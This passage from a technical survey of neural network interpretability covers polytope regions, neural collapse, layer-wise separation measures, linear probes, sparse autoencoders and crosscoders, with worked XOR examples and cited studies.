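But this doesn't show that regions are better than directions. Any network that represents similar inputs in similar ways will produce meaningful clusters, and Black and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour search relies on the same property. They also looked for directions in the fourth layer of a small GPT-2 model, using a method that breaks hidden representations into a sum of 64 parts. Those directions were also largely free of mixed meanings.

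The second prediction was that boundaries lie more densely between inputs with different meanings. To measure this density, Black and colleagues took pairs of images, counted the units that were on for one image and off for the other, and divided by the distance between the two hidden representations. The density was higher for pairs from different classes than for pairs from the same class in the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained network. The gap widened in layers closer to the output, where the representations are more informative about the class.

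The difference was statistically significant because there were so many pairs (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but it was too small for a user to tell from the density between two images whether they belong to the same class. The measure may also miss some boundaries because, as Gaines and Bi point out, a path between two inputs can cross the same bent hyperplane more than once. If it crosses twice, the unit ends in its starting state and adds nothing to the count.

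The third prediction was that dense boundaries mark the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. If so, scaling a hidden representation should change the predicted class mainly where it crosses many boundaries. Black and colleagues found a dense band of boundaries roughly halfway to the origin when they scaled representations down. The band appeared even in random directions, though not in untrained networks. When they scaled representations up, however, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries. They concluded that the boundaries mark at most the inner end of the range.

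The predicted class can change without the input crossing any unit's boundary. Within a single region, the class scores are affine functions of the input, so one score can overtake another anywhere in the region. In the hand-worked XOR network, the answer changes along lines that are parallel to the hidden units' boundaries but separate from them.

Black and colleagues acknowledged that the polytope lens gives up the convenience of directions that mean the same thing everywhere. It replaces them with directions that are valid only within particular regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially. They said "we're not sure" whether the gains justify this. A commenter on the online version of their work objected that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, including one with random weights, and asked how the regions would help to break a network down into meaningful parts. The same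 objection applies to the description of ordinary networks as kernel machines.

Lee Sharkey, one of the lead authors, conceded part of the objection, replying that clustering does not decompose a representation and that this was one of the main questions to settle before polytopes could be really useful. A clustering method puts each representation in exactly one group. It can have a group for dogs on grass and another for dogs on sand, but it can't represent "dog" and "grass" as separate parts that combine.

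### What became of the polytope lens

Two of the original team, Dan Braun and Sharkey, later moved from studying regions to studying weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits a network's parameters into simple components that are faithful to the original parameters, with only a few needed for any one input. The interpretability company Goodfire has since applied a successor of this method to a language model. Like the polytope lens, these methods allow different inputs to use different parts of the network, but they look for parts that can be reused across inputs instead of giving every region its own description.

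Other researchers still use regions but define them differently. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) labels each region with the output class that the network assigns to it, so the regions have a meaning even if no one interprets their boundaries. In *The Polytopal Neural Network*, Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026) build a polytope structure into each layer during training, so that the layer describes an input by how well it matches a set of learned "aspects". They report a minimal loss of performance.

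The best practical results so far come from regions unrelated to ReLU boundaries. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted up to 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds to the hidden representations of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each cloud has a centre and ten directions in which the representations around it vary most. Some clouds covered a single word, such as "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films or emotions. Unlike the clusters in the polytope lens, the clouds can describe some variation within a group, because they give each representation a position relative to a centre.

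Shafran and colleagues also used the clouds to change what the models wrote. Moving a hidden representation towards a cloud's centre steered the text more effectively than features from sparse autoencoders in most settings, and typically scored about twice as high on a combined measure of coherence and fit with the intended concept. This supports Black and colleagues' suspicion that location matters as well as direction. The method doesn't use the units' own boundaries, so its success isn't evidence that they are the right way to divide the space.

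## Do trained networks reach the geometry that the theory predicts?

Duan and colleagues trained hidden layers directly towards the target geometry, in which examples of one class coincide and different classes lie as far apart as possible. Researchers have found that many image classifiers trained by ordinary backpropagation, which sets no such target, also come close to this geometry in their last hidden layer, at least on their training examples.

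### Neural collapse

A network that classifies every training example correctly still has a loss above zero, because it could be more confident, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this stage in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three families of convolutional networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image data sets, from MNIST to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs. For each of the 21 combinations, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the model with the lowest final test error, training 480 models in total.

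Four things happened in the last hidden layer and the output layer of these networks. Together they make up neural collapse.

| What happens | What Papyan and colleagues measured |
|---|---|
| The examples of each class gather at their class mean | Variation within classes, relative to variation between the class means |
| The class means end up equally far from the overall mean, with equal angles between them that are as large as possible | Differences in length between the class means, and the cosine of the angle for each pair |
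| Each class's output weights point in the direction of its class mean | Distance between the weights and the means, after rescaling |
| The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest | Share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagree |

All of these properties became more pronounced during training, and kept doing so well after the training error reached zero. Collapse is a matter of degree, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that signs of it appear before the network fits all its training data.

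Papyan and colleagues argue that collapse brings practical benefits. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations. The median change was 0.35 percentage points. Fooling the networks also required larger changes to an image. But the learning rate fell tenfold twice during each run, which may account for some of the improvement.

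### How collapse compares with the target geometry

Two classes are farthest apart when their means lie in opposite directions from the overall mean, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1. Three classes can't all be opposite one another. To find the limit for C classes, let u₁, …, u_C be vectors of length 1 that point from the overall mean towards the class means. The squared length of their sum can't be negative, so

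0 ≤ ‖u₁ + … + u_C‖² = C + C(C − 1) × (average cosine).

The average cosine is therefore at least −1/(C − 1). For three classes this is −½, an angle of 120 degrees. The angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes and barely more than 90 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. In Papyan and colleagues' networks, the cosines approached −1/(C − 1).

The target geometry for kernel networks gives the same arrangement. With many classes, a Gaussian kernel can give every pair of classes a kernel value close to 0, which makes their images in feature space nearly perpendicular unit vectors. Subtracting the mean from each of C perpendicular unit vectors changes the inner product of any two from 0 to −1/C and the squared length of each from 1 to 1 − 1/C, so the cosine between any two becomes −1/(C − 1).

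The same calculation applies to an ordinary ReLU network if we treat its last activation function as the feature map of the output layer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the inner product of two hidden representations can't be less than 0. Collapse is a slightly weaker condition than the target, though, because adding the same vector to every hidden representation preserves collapse but changes the kernel values.

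Networks trained end to end thus approach almost the same arrangement that Duan and colleagues derived as ideal. This supports their theory, but it also means the arrangement isn't an advantage specific to kernel networks.

Collapse also makes the output layer easier to interpret. Once the output weights point towards the class means, the boundary between two classes is the hyperplane of points equally far from both means. Papyan and colleagues prove that this follows from the positions of the examples, both for output weights that minimise the squared error and for the maximum-margin weights that gradient descent approaches with the usual classification loss. A user can describe each hyperplane by the two classes it separates, but this doesn't give the hidden units a meaning.

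A network can classify correctly without collapse. In the hand-worked XOR network, the hidden layer maps the two inputs with answer 0 to (0, 0) and (2, 1), and both inputs with answer 1 to (1, 0). The variance within classes is ten times the variance between the class means, but a line still separates the classes.

### From layer to layer

In kernel networks, every hidden layer has the same target. Researchers have used several measures to test whether the earlier layers of ordinary networks also separate the classes.

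Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, used kernels to analyse networks that they had trained by backpropagation. For each layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. Pass 10,000 images through the network up to that layer, and compute a Gaussian kernel matrix from the hidden representations.
2. Keep only the first d principal components in the kernel's feature space.
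3. Fit a linear classifier to these components and measure its error.

A low error with few components means that the main differences between examples are differences between classes. In XOR, with the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²), the correct labels correspond to the last of the four components of the raw inputs, so the classifier needs all four. In the output of the kernel hidden unit that solved XOR, the labels correspond to the second component, so the classifier needs only two.

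Montavon and colleagues applied this method to small versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared a plain fully connected network, one pretrained without labels, and a convolutional network. In general, later layers gave lower errors with fewer components. On MNIST, the plain network separated the digits mainly in its first layers, while the other two did more of the separation in their last layers. On CIFAR-10, the plain network separated the classes little until its last layer. A higher learning rate or longer training shifted more of the plain MNIST network's separation to its first layers.

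*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses a simpler measure, the linear probe, to monitor networks. A probe is a linear classifier fitted to the hidden representation at one layer, without changing the network. It finds new hyperplanes that separate the classes, regardless of where the units' own hyperplanes lie.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probes' error on new images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last of 16 blocks:

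| Position of the probe | Error |
|---|---|
| Input | 99% |
| After block 3 | 88% |
| After block 7 | 76% |
| After block 13 | 51% |
| After block 16 | 31% |

The error rose only once between neighbouring blocks, from 76% to 77%. The layers can't add information about the image, so the improvement must come from making the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. This can happen without training. In a small convolutional network with random weights, probe error on MNIST fell from 8% to 2%. To assess fairly what a layer has learned, we therefore need to compare it with an untrained network.

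He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a more exact pattern. Their measure, D, compares the spread within classes to the spread between class means:

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺).

Here S_w and S_b are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. In many trained image classifiers, each layer multiplied D by about the same factor ρ, so D after l layers was roughly ρˡ times its value at the input. In a fully connected network with 20 layers, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every 3.5 layers and fell to about 2% of its original value by the last hidden layer.

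During training, the lower layers began to reduce D first, and the upper layers caught up later. In one 20-layer network trained for 600 epochs, equal progress per layer began to appear around epoch 100. This pattern generally appeared before neural collapse.

But the pattern depends on the network's architecture and training. He and Su found that it disappeared without batch normalisation, and that in ResNets it held only from block to block. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (Shi, Pan and Dokmanić, 2024) states that just as many networks break the law as follow it. In its experiments, the later layers did most of the separating when the activation function was strongly nonlinear and training had little noise, while the earlier layers did more when the nonlinearity was weak and there was a lot of noise.

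Shi and colleagues explain this by analogy with a chain of blocks joined by springs. When one end is pulled steadily, friction keeps the far springs from stretching, but shaking the chain spreads the stretch more evenly. Friction corresponds to nonlinearity, and shaking to noise. The model reproduces the patterns they observed, though they did not derive it from the equations for training a network.

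Most mathematical results are for linear networks, which have no activation functions. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a constant factor for another idealised case, where the total reduction depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width.

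These results show why the choice of measure matters. Suppose two classes have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each class has variance 1 in both directions. Halving the second coordinate reduces the ratio of total variances from 2 to 1.25, but He and Su's D stays at 1 and a linear classifier does no better. A linear layer can therefore appear to separate the classes when it has only shrunk a direction that doesn't distinguish them.

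XOR shows a similar disagreement. The table adds the separation index, which is the share of examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. *A geometric approach for accelerating neural networks designed for classification problems* uses this index to evaluate layers.

| Measure | Raw inputs | Hand-worked ReLU layer | Kernel hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the best linear probe | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
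| Separation index | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance within classes divided by variance between class means | infinite | 10 | 0 |

Two of the three measures show that the ReLU layer's classes are still far from the target geometry, although the probe result alone would suggest that they had reached it.

Research on collapse in earlier layers is less settled. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. The last hidden layer collapsed first and most completely, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. Hui and colleagues describe this result as preliminary. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that collapse took 250 epochs in a network of depth 3 and 340 in one of depth 7. But the criterion for collapse was five times stricter for the deeper network,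 so this comparison doesn't show that depth slows collapse.

### Finding the layer where separation stalls

Layer-by-layer measurements could help someone debug a network that trains end to end. Alain and Bengio demonstrated this with a deliberately bad design, a network of 128 fully connected layers for classifying MNIST, with an added connection that bypassed the first half. The network could then train, and its loss gave no sign of a problem, but probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal. Duan and colleagues wanted users to be able to locate this kind of fault, and Alain and Bengio found it without kernel units or layer-wise training.

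Shi and colleagues used a similar measurement to decide which layers to remove. In a 20-layer network trained on MNIST, separation stopped improving after about layer 13 and got worse in some later layers. They removed the layers above layer 13 and trained a new output layer, which gave a test accuracy of 89.6%. Retraining the whole shortened network raised the accuracy to 90.1%.

They also used the measurements to adjust training. In a convolutional network, the later layers did most of the separating, which suggested that training needed more noise. Adding 5% dropout, which switches off random units during training, evened out the layers' contributions and improved test accuracy. Increasing it to 30% shifted too much of the separation to the early layers, and accuracy fell. In most of their experiments, accuracy was highest when the layers contributed most evenly, but when they varied the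 learning rate on CIFAR-10, a slightly uneven division was best.

This is a good use of monitoring because the measurement suggested both what to change and in which direction. But the evidence is a proof of concept. Shi and colleagues did not show that their method finds a good setting with less computation than trying several dropout rates and comparing accuracy on held-out data.

He and Su provide some evidence that the measurements contain information missing from the training loss. They compared two networks with about the same training loss and training accuracy. The one whose layers made equal progress reached a test accuracy of 23.85%, while the other, trained with some of its weights frozen, reached 19.67%. Freezing could have lowered the test accuracy in other ways, though, and He and Su acknowledge that some networks with good test accuracy don't follow the law.

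Probe error can also stall at a layer that is working correctly. Suppose one layer of an XOR network computes s = x₁ + x₂, and the next computes relu(s) and relu(s − 1). The best probe makes one error on the raw inputs, one on s, and none on the next layer. The layer that computes s appears to contribute nothing, but the next layer depends on it. A user would therefore need to test what happens when the layer is removed before concluding that it is useless. None of these studies tested whether people find unknown faults faster with such measurements than without them.

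### Training examples and new examples

Collapse on the training examples doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. Hui and colleagues repeated the measurements on training and test images, using several types of network and five data sets. The variation within classes became very small on the training images in many cases, but not all. It remained substantial on the test images in every case.

Collapse on the training images and collapse on the test images can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the final networks showed less collapse on the training images but more compact classes on the test images. A user who judged these networks by collapse on the training images would prefer those trained on the least data. As with the pairwise loss of kernel networks, collapse needs to be measured on examples that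 the network has not trained on.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* disputes that collapse is typical even in the last hidden layer, arguing that inspections of deep networks and of the visual cortex do not support this. Differences within a class clearly persist in many networks, so the disagreement may partly reflect how long the networks trained and which examples the researchers inspected.

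### What happens to differences within a class

When collapse does occur, it removes differences within a class that another task may need. Suppose a network learns to sort ten types of image into animals and objects, with five types in each group. If all animals end up at one point and all objects at another, a classifier that uses only these points can't tell a cat from a frog, and its accuracy on the ten types can't exceed 20%.

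Hui and colleagues tested a less extreme case. They trained one network to distinguish odd digits from even ones, and another to distinguish animals from objects. They saved both at various stages of training and retrained each saved version to recognise the individual digits or types of image. The more a version had collapsed, the worse it did after retraining.

This limits the module reuse that Duan and colleagues proposed. A lower module that reaches its target perfectly on one task may be a poor choice for a task with finer categories. Their check against the new task's target matrix should reveal the problem if the user has labels for that task. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2023) makes the related argument that separating the classes too much can cause overfitting on a single task.

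### What a separated layer has learned

Measures of separation show that a layer distinguishes the classes, but not which features it uses to do so. If every training picture of a boat contains water, a layer that detects water can group boats together and separate them from cars. Its kernel matrix and probe error could be the same as those of a layer that detects hulls. Telling the two layers apart would require pictures of boats on land or a way to change what a layer detects.

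Linear probes can test for properties other than the class label, such as whether an image contains water. But a probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. For example, we can add a third hidden unit, relu(x₁), to the hand-worked XOR network and give it an output weight of zero. A probe can then recover x₁ perfectly from the hidden representation, although the new unit has no effect on the output. Without that unit, no probe could recover x₁, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same hidden representation.

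The probe may also learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the representation. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In a control task for language, each word gets a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If the probe does almost as well on this task as on the real one, its success on the real task is weak evidence that the representation encodes the property.

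Control tasks don't show whether the network uses the information. To test that, researchers can remove the property from the hidden representation and see whether the output changes, a method called amnesic probing. In the XOR example, setting the third unit to zero leaves every output the same, which shows that the network doesn't use that unit. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

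### Collapse in language models

Predicting the next token is also a classification task, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. But most language models cannot fully collapse, because their hidden representations have too few dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a hidden representation of 768 numbers. Placing its 50,257 class means at equal, maximal angles would take 50,256 dimensions.

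The same text can also have different next words. "She opened the" might continue with "door" in one training document and "letter" in another. If all the preceding text is identical, the model has one hidden representation for both cases, which can't equal two different class means. Developers also often train language models for less than one pass through the data. Hui and colleagues point out that such models don't collapse, because they never fit their training set, but can still perform as well on new examples as models that collapse.

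Experiments have found only partial versions of these patterns. He and Su report that equal progress per layer does not appear to hold for BERT, a 2018 language model. They suggest this may be because BERT's layers learn features of individual tokens, while the measurements were of whole sentences. In *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), Robert Wu and Vardan Papyan found that, among small language models, larger ones came closer to some properties of collapse, and that this was linked to better performance on new text.

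Even complete collapse would be of limited use for interpreting a language model. It would group together all contexts that lead to the same next token, however different they were and however the model arrived at that token. A user can already see the predicted token in the model's output.

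## How do interpretability methods for ordinary networks compare?

Because single units often respond to several unrelated things, most interpretability researchers look for learned features in combinations of units. Their working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden representations. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues write this as

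h ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ,

where h is the hidden representation, φᵢ is the direction of feature i, and αᵢ is the feature's strength for the current input. If the hypothesis holds, the inner product φᵢ·h roughly measures the feature, and adding a multiple of φᵢ to h changes the network's behaviour accordingly.

The strong version of the hypothesis applies to all concepts, and the weak version only to some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the success of linear probes and of steering along single directions. But they call the hypothesis a useful approximation rather than a law because they also list several counterexamples, such as features that occupy more than one dimension.

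Transformers, the networks behind most language models, give another reason to study more than individual units. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. No activation function acts on that list one coordinate at a time, so its coordinates have no special status and don't define unit boundaries.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), no rotation of the axes can give every feature its own axis. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of directions and describes each hidden representation with a few of them. The network under study stays frozen, and its hidden representations serve as training data. The standard version computes

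z = relu(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

and training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The encoder turns h into a much longer list z of feature strengths. The decoder rebuilds h from z, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss penalizes errors in rebuilding h, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Developers usually fix the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the columns to compensate, lowering the penalty without making z sparser.

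Two numbers are enough to represent three features if the features rarely occur together. Let the features' directions be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and suppose the encoder uses the same directions with no bias. If only the first feature is present, h is (1, 0) and z is (1, 0, 0), so the decoder rebuilds h exactly. If the first two are present together, h is (0.5, 0.87) and z is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the autoencoder gives the right two features nonzero values but halves their strengths.

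The penalty causes a smaller error even when one feature occurs alone. For a feature with true strength s and estimated strength z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, so every estimate comes out slightly too low. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A JumpReLU autoencoder leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, while a top-k autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths for each input.

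To name a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what those inputs have in common. That description is a guess from examples, so Barez and colleagues recommend testing it by intervening on the feature. If a feature is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", removing it should stop the model from expressing the concept, activating it alone should produce text about the bridge, and neither change should affect unrelated text. The label can still be correct if the model expresses the concept after the feature is removed, because other features may carry the same information.

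### Half-spaces again

An encoder unit computes relu(w·h + b), like any ordinary hidden unit, so it is on in a half-space. In the example with three features, the first feature is on wherever the first coordinate of h is positive. A JumpReLU feature is also on in a half-space, but its threshold shifts the boundary. A top-k feature is on only where its score is positive and fewer than k other features score higher, so its region can have several pieces.

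Researchers who gave up on interpreting the network's own hyperplanes have instead fitted a larger set of new ones. The new hyperplanes are easier to interpret because they were trained so that few are active at once, whereas the network's own were trained to lower its loss.

According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people interpret a feature's half-space rather than its direction. The direction alone doesn't determine which inputs activate the feature, because activation also depends on the bias. People choose a label by looking at the activating inputs, so the label describes that set of inputs.

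### Concepts that no half-space can isolate

Suppose inputs form three groups, at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. A standard feature covers a half-line, and any half-line that includes the middle group also includes one of the others, so no single standard feature can pick out the middle group alone. Real networks may contain similar arrangements. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points to features that depend on the size of a hidden representation as well as its direction, and to days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle.

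They tested the consequences on clusters of points in two dimensions, scoring each feature by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of activating inputs that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the feature. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had features with a perfect score of 1 for a cluster that a line could separate from the rest, but their scores never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate.

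Top-k autoencoders have a different weakness because they activate the same number of features, k, for every input. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters in 128 dimensions that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. A top-k autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of directions, so no single k suited all five. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders adjusted the number of active features to the cluster.

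To deal with both problems, Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE, which measures distances instead of projections. Each feature has a prototype wᵢ, a point in the space of hidden representations, and the encoder computes

z = sparsemax(−λ‖h − w₁‖², −λ‖h − w₂‖², …).

Sparsemax turns a list of scores into nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, with exact zeros for low scores. In the example on the line, with prototypes at −1, 0 and 1 and λ = 1, the middle feature's strength is 1 − |h| between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so one feature now isolates the middle group.

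SpaDE doesn't abandon flat boundaries, though. Expanding the square gives

−λ‖h − wᵢ‖² = −λ‖h‖² + 2λ wᵢ·h − λ‖wᵢ‖².

The first term is the same for every feature, and adding the same number to all the scores doesn't change the result of sparsemax. Without that term, each score is a weighted sum plus a constant, as in an ordinary encoder. The difference is that the features compete, which lets several flat pieces enclose a prototype.

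SpaDE had features with perfect scores for both kinds of cluster, and for the parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. On hidden representations from the vision model DINOv2, it had the highest-scoring features for the ten types of image tested, including a perfect score for tench, a kind of fish. These tests suit SpaDE because their concepts are mutually exclusive and tend to form clusters. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim it is the best design in general. It relies on distance to separate concepts, and it can split one concept into several special cases.

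Another solution is to combine ordinary features, and Zhang and colleagues prove exactly when this works. Their conditions use the convex hull of a concept, which is the smallest convex shape that contains all its inputs. For a finite set of inputs, one half-space can isolate the concept if and only if its hull doesn't touch the hull of all the other inputs. Several half-spaces together can isolate it if and only if its hull contains none of the other inputs.

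In XOR, the hulls of the two classes are the diagonals of the square. They cross at (½, ½), so a single half-space can't separate the classes. But neither diagonal contains a corner of the other class, and the overlap of two half-spaces can isolate one class, for example x₁ + x₂ > ½ and x₁ + x₂ < 3/2. This overlap is the same diagonal stripe that the hand-worked ReLU network produced. On the line, the overlap of two half-lines can isolate the group at 0, but no overlap of half-lines can isolate the groups at −1 and 1 together, because their hull contains 0.

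Combining features also helps in trained autoencoders. For a surrounded cluster in two dimensions, the best ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.41, and requiring seven features to be on at once raised this to 0.89. On image representations from DINOv3, five features raised the score for tench from 0.45 to 0.77. For one-star reviews on Yelp, three features raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59. Of the 15 image and text concepts, 13 had their best ReLU score with more than one feature. A person who labels ReLU features one at a time would miss how well the whole dictionary can pick out a concept. However, a single feature from a top-k autoencoder gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15 concepts.

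### How reliable are the features?

A feature's label can fit the examples and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B and looked for features that mark the first letter of a token. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched the letter. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so "a b near the start" would be a better label. A rule describing this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

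Features can also have unexpected gaps. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with "s" that is off for "short" because a separate feature for "short" is on. This is called feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose the representation of "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial "s" and one for the word. Using both features gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them must have a strength of √2, but its penalty is only about 1.41λ. The feature for initial "s" then has to be off for "short", and training can turn it off by tilting its hyperplane until "short" lies on the off side.

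A feature can fail to activate where it should even when no more specific feature has taken over from it. In one of the autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues studied, the feature for "s" was off for 682 tokens that start with "s". For 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" was on. That feature also covered "estanding", which starts with "e", so the two features overlapped without either being a special case of the other.

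The person who trains the autoencoder partly determines the number of features. In a larger autoencoder, one feature for "bank" may split usefully into "investment bank" and "river bank", or unhelpfully into detectors that respond to the word in any context. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting weights often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent features with clear meanings are the most stable. A claim about a single rare feature may therefore hold for only one training run of the autoencoder.

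Overlap between directions may contribute to this instability, because it allows several combinations of features to give the same representation. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, calculated how close to perpendicular the directions could be. With m features in d dimensions, the cosine between any two directions can stay below about √(20 ln m / d), which is 0.29 for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions. Published autoencoders often exceeded the calculated limit.

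Autoencoders can also split a curved feature into many pieces. A circle needs only two dimensions, but a hyperplane can cut off a short arc of it, so an autoencoder can cover the circle with many features, each active on one arc. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), an autoencoder trained on points from a circle kept lowering its loss this way with dozens of features. The result is sparse and accurate, but it splits one concept across many features.

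A curved concept can also take up features that would otherwise represent other concepts. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that n features reduce the loss on a curved concept to n^(−β). Adding one more feature then lowers the loss in proportion to n^(−(1+β)) if it goes to the curved concept, or i^(−(1+α)) if it goes to the i-th simple concept. The total loss is lowest when these reductions are equal, which makes i proportional to n^((1+β)/(1+α)). If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an autoencoder ten times as large finds only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In a simulation with one common curved concept, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts.

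Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave like this, because nobody knows the frequencies and shapes of the concepts in real networks. When they also let the points' distance from the centre vary, adding features soon stopped helping, and the autoencoder no longer divided the shape into small pieces.

Even a well-labelled dictionary of features leaves out part of a model's computation. Cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, use learned features to imitate a transformer's fully connected blocks. When researchers replaced all those blocks in an 18-layer model with the imitation, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. They can make the match exact for a single prompt by copying the original attention patterns and adding correction terms, which contain whatever the features don't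 capture.

### Following features through training

An autoencoder describes the network at one moment. Fitting a separate one to each saved stage of training, or checkpoint, doesn't show how the features change, because nothing links feature 12 in one autoencoder to feature 12 in the next. A crosscoder solves this by fitting one list of features to several checkpoints at once:

z = relu(Σ_c W_enc^c h_c + b) and ĥ_c = W_dec^c z + b_c.

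Here h_c is the hidden representation of the same text at checkpoint c. Each feature is a half-space in the combined space of all the checkpoints, so it is on for the same inputs at every checkpoint. A crosscoder therefore can't show a boundary moving, but its decoder has separate weights for each checkpoint, which show a feature growing or fading.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study how three language models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. Each model has about a billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens of training to over 90% after 4 billion, and then stayed level.

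For each feature, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing it at each checkpoint would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided each effect by the total over the checkpoints. These are some of the results for Pythia:

| What activates the feature | Share of effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
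| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Grammatical features replaced detectors for particular word fragments, and some appeared after accuracy had stopped improving. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, features for single languages partly merged into shared ones, though Hindi and Arabic kept more features of their own. Plots of unit boundaries might have shown that the middle layer was still changing, but they could not have shown that a feature for prepositions was forming there.

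The labels are partly subjective, and features from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret. Bayazit and colleagues also estimated the effects from gradients instead of removing each feature and measuring the result. A crosscoder also can't reveal a feature that appears and disappears between two of the chosen checkpoints.

A study from October 2026 found that a language model's outputs can mislead researchers about when it learned something. The model scores each token v by the inner product h·w_v, where h is the last hidden representation and w_v is that token's row of output weights. Its choice between "are" and "is" therefore depends on which side of the hyperplane h·(w_are − w_is) = 0 contains h. If that hyperplane is badly placed, the model can choose the wrong verb even though h contains the right information.

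In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. By training step 512, a linear probe could read almost perfectly from h whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. To track changes in the output weights, they fitted a crosscoder to the rows, which requires the saved weights but no text. The rows changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. Around the same time, probes on the rows of a smaller Pythia model began to distinguish categories of words, such as nouns for animals. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came 1–3% of the way through the main training phase, but it did not stand out clearly from chance.

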